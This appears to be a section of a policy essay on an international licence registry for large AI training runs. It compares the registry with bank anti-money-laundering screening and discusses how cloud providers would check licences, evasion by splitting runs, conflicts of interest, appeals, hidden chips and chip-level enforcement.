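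An exact match on a licence number proves only that the licence exists. A company could use another company's number, or a front company could rent the chips for someone else. The registry could reduce the first risk by giving each licence holder a secret digital key to sign its requests. To detect a front company, the provider would still have to find out who owned the customer, and would face the same difficulties with shell companies that banks do.

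The provider would also have to work out which customers need a licence. A bank screens every customer, but the registry would cover only those using more than a certain amount of computing power. Heim and colleagues consider it feasible for providers to identify them. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing, and from this they can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. Power use and traffic between machines can help them tell whether the customer is training a large model or running an existing one. Customers could disguise their work, though this would probably slow it down. Providers cannot normally see a customer's code or data, so they could not tell whether the customer was training the model described in its licence.

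A licence holder could also get around the rules by splitting a run among several providers. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers broke up their payments to stay below that amount. Suppose a licence allows 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its holder performs 2 × 10²⁵ at each of three providers. Each provider sees a customer within the licensed limit, but the total is twice that limit. The registry could catch this if providers reported the operations used under each licence number and it kept a running total. Providers would then not need to share customer data with one another, which competition law may restrict.

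Cutting off a customer is easier than the other steps. Heim and colleagues rate it "highly feasible" because providers control the machines and already close accounts for other reasons.

Having few compute providers makes supervision easier but creates a conflict of interest that is less common in banking. Google trains its own models and has also rented chips to Anthropic, a competitor. In 2024 Microsoft had close financial ties with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. Under a registry, such a provider could delay a competitor's licence check or learn about the competitor's plans from the licence. It would also have to deny itself compute if its own licence lapsed.

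Heim and colleagues warn that linked companies have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, rules to keep providers independent of their customers, and perhaps licences for providers. When a provider trains its own models, it would be safest for the regulator to receive the chip-use data directly and do the check itself. When the customer is a rival of the provider, the registry could return only "valid" or "not valid", and the law could give the provider an hour to act on the result.

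### The case for the registry

The strongest reason to involve compute providers is that they can stop a run, while an inspector who finds a violation can only report it. Egan and Heim also point out that a provider can suspend a customer's access to a chip at any time, whereas a government cannot take back a chip after export. A government that relied on cloud access could therefore permit more and correct its mistakes later.

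The check should also cost far less than the one banks carry out. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They proposed that checks on compute customers start at roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which would have affected few customers and few providers. More companies train at that scale now, so the threshold would have to rise or the number of checks would grow. Either way, providers would look up a limited number of licences, while banks have to screen millions of people.

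States could also start before everyone agreed. A few countries with large cloud industries could recognise one another's licences and let others join later.

### Would states accept it?

Many governments would refuse to let a foreign committee decide whether their companies may train a model. AI has military uses, and a licence application could reveal trade secrets or weaknesses in a country's defences. Heim and colleagues expect the United States and China to be tempted to misuse any access an oversight system gave them.

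The approach of Trager and colleagues could avoid this problem. National authorities would issue the licences, and the international body would only record them and check that each country's system met a common standard. Each government would keep control over its own companies, and secret details would stay in the country. Providers everywhere could still look up a foreign customer in one place.

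If countries issue the licences themselves, a lenient one could license almost anyone to attract investment. Heim and colleagues compare this with Ireland's use of low corporate taxes. A treaty body could threaten to stop recognising such a country's licences, but it would probably hesitate to threaten a powerful member. National licences still seem the better starting point, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept international ones.

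Military projects would remain a gap. If the treaty exempted them, as Trager and colleagues propose, a state could move a civilian training run into a defence ministry's data centre. If it included them, some states might not sign.

### Would providers refuse too many customers?

Compute providers would have less reason than banks to refuse their biggest customers, because they earn far more from each one. In the example above, renting 100,000 chips for 20 days costs $96 million, so the provider would be more tempted to accept a doubtful licence than to reject a good one.

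Smaller customers face a greater risk of being refused service. Suppose a university group wants 64 chips for a week. At the same speed and rent as before, it would pay about $21,500 and could perform about 1.5 × 10²² operations. This would require approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues but would fall far below the GPT-4 threshold. With a low threshold, some providers might refuse any unlicensed customer that came near it.

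Vague warning signs would make this worse. Egan and Heim's possible signs include directors with links to research institutions in a "country of concern". A provider could easily read that as a reason to avoid foreign scientists altogether, even though Egan and Heim propose only a report to the government.

Compute providers should be able to rely on a customer's licence. A provider that checked that the licence number was valid and kept a record should not be penalised if the customer later turns out to have lied to the licensing authority. This protection should not cover a provider that knew about the lie or was checking its own subsidiary. Customers below the threshold should need no licence, and providers should have to give a written reason when they refuse a customer.

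### What a company could do about a mistake

The draft treaty lets states bring disputes but gives companies no appeal. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge another state's complaint and five days to reply. A company that disagreed with a pause order would have to persuade its government to take up the case. People on the UN's list were in much the same position before the Council created the Ombudsperson.

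Heim and colleagues mention an appeal process for licensing decisions without describing it in detail. An independent reviewer modelled on the Ombudsperson could hear the appeals, but would have to work much faster. Nine months is a long time to wait for a bank account, and a half-trained model could become obsolete in that time.

Supporters of fast withdrawals may worry that a company could finish its training run while it appeals. The provider could prevent this by stopping the run at once and keeping the latest saved copy of the model while a reviewer had, say, 14 days to decide. Companies regularly save copies during training, so the company could resume from the last one if it won. At $2 an hour, a mistaken withdrawal would then cost the company in the example about $67 million in rent, plus whatever it lost to competitors. The treaty body should have to pay at least part of that, which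 would also discourage it from suspending licences on weak evidence.

National courts should hear a case if the reviewer fails to decide it in time. The EU courts' judgments on Yassin Kadi suggest that national courts would ask for evidence whatever the treaty's terms.

### Operators outside the treaty

Companies that own their chips have no compute provider to check the registry and refuse them service, which is why Egan and Heim, and also Heim and colleagues, consider applying the rules to in-house computing as well. The treaty would not cover companies in states outside it, and strict rules in some countries could drive risky projects to others.

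The draft by Scher and colleagues would bar members from selling AI chips to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors could monitor their use. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, which are far more dangerous than any enforcement measure in the FATF's system.

Hidden chips are harder to deal with. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them. Many of the rest belong to small known companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed above, a hidden site with 5,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations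 in six days, but would need more than a year to reach the 7 × 10²⁵ in the main example.

The problem would grow over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a site could train an equally capable model with about a ninth of the computing power after two years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed falls, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of any such agreement to fail.

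A licence registry has no effect on a compute provider that never checks it, just as a sanctions list has no effect on a money dealer who never reads it. The registry could still cover the largest training runs, which are the hardest to hide, and other measures could track new chips from the factory onward.

A stronger option would be to build enforcement of the licence into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design in which a small processor on each chip holds a signed digital certificate. A regulator renews the certificate periodically, and the chip slows down or stops if the certificate expires. A licence withdrawal would then take effect even in a data centre whose owner ignored the law. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, and existing chips would have to be modified or replaced. Whoever controlled the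 renewals could also switch off another country's data centres, so a government that objected to the registry would have even more reason to object to the chips.
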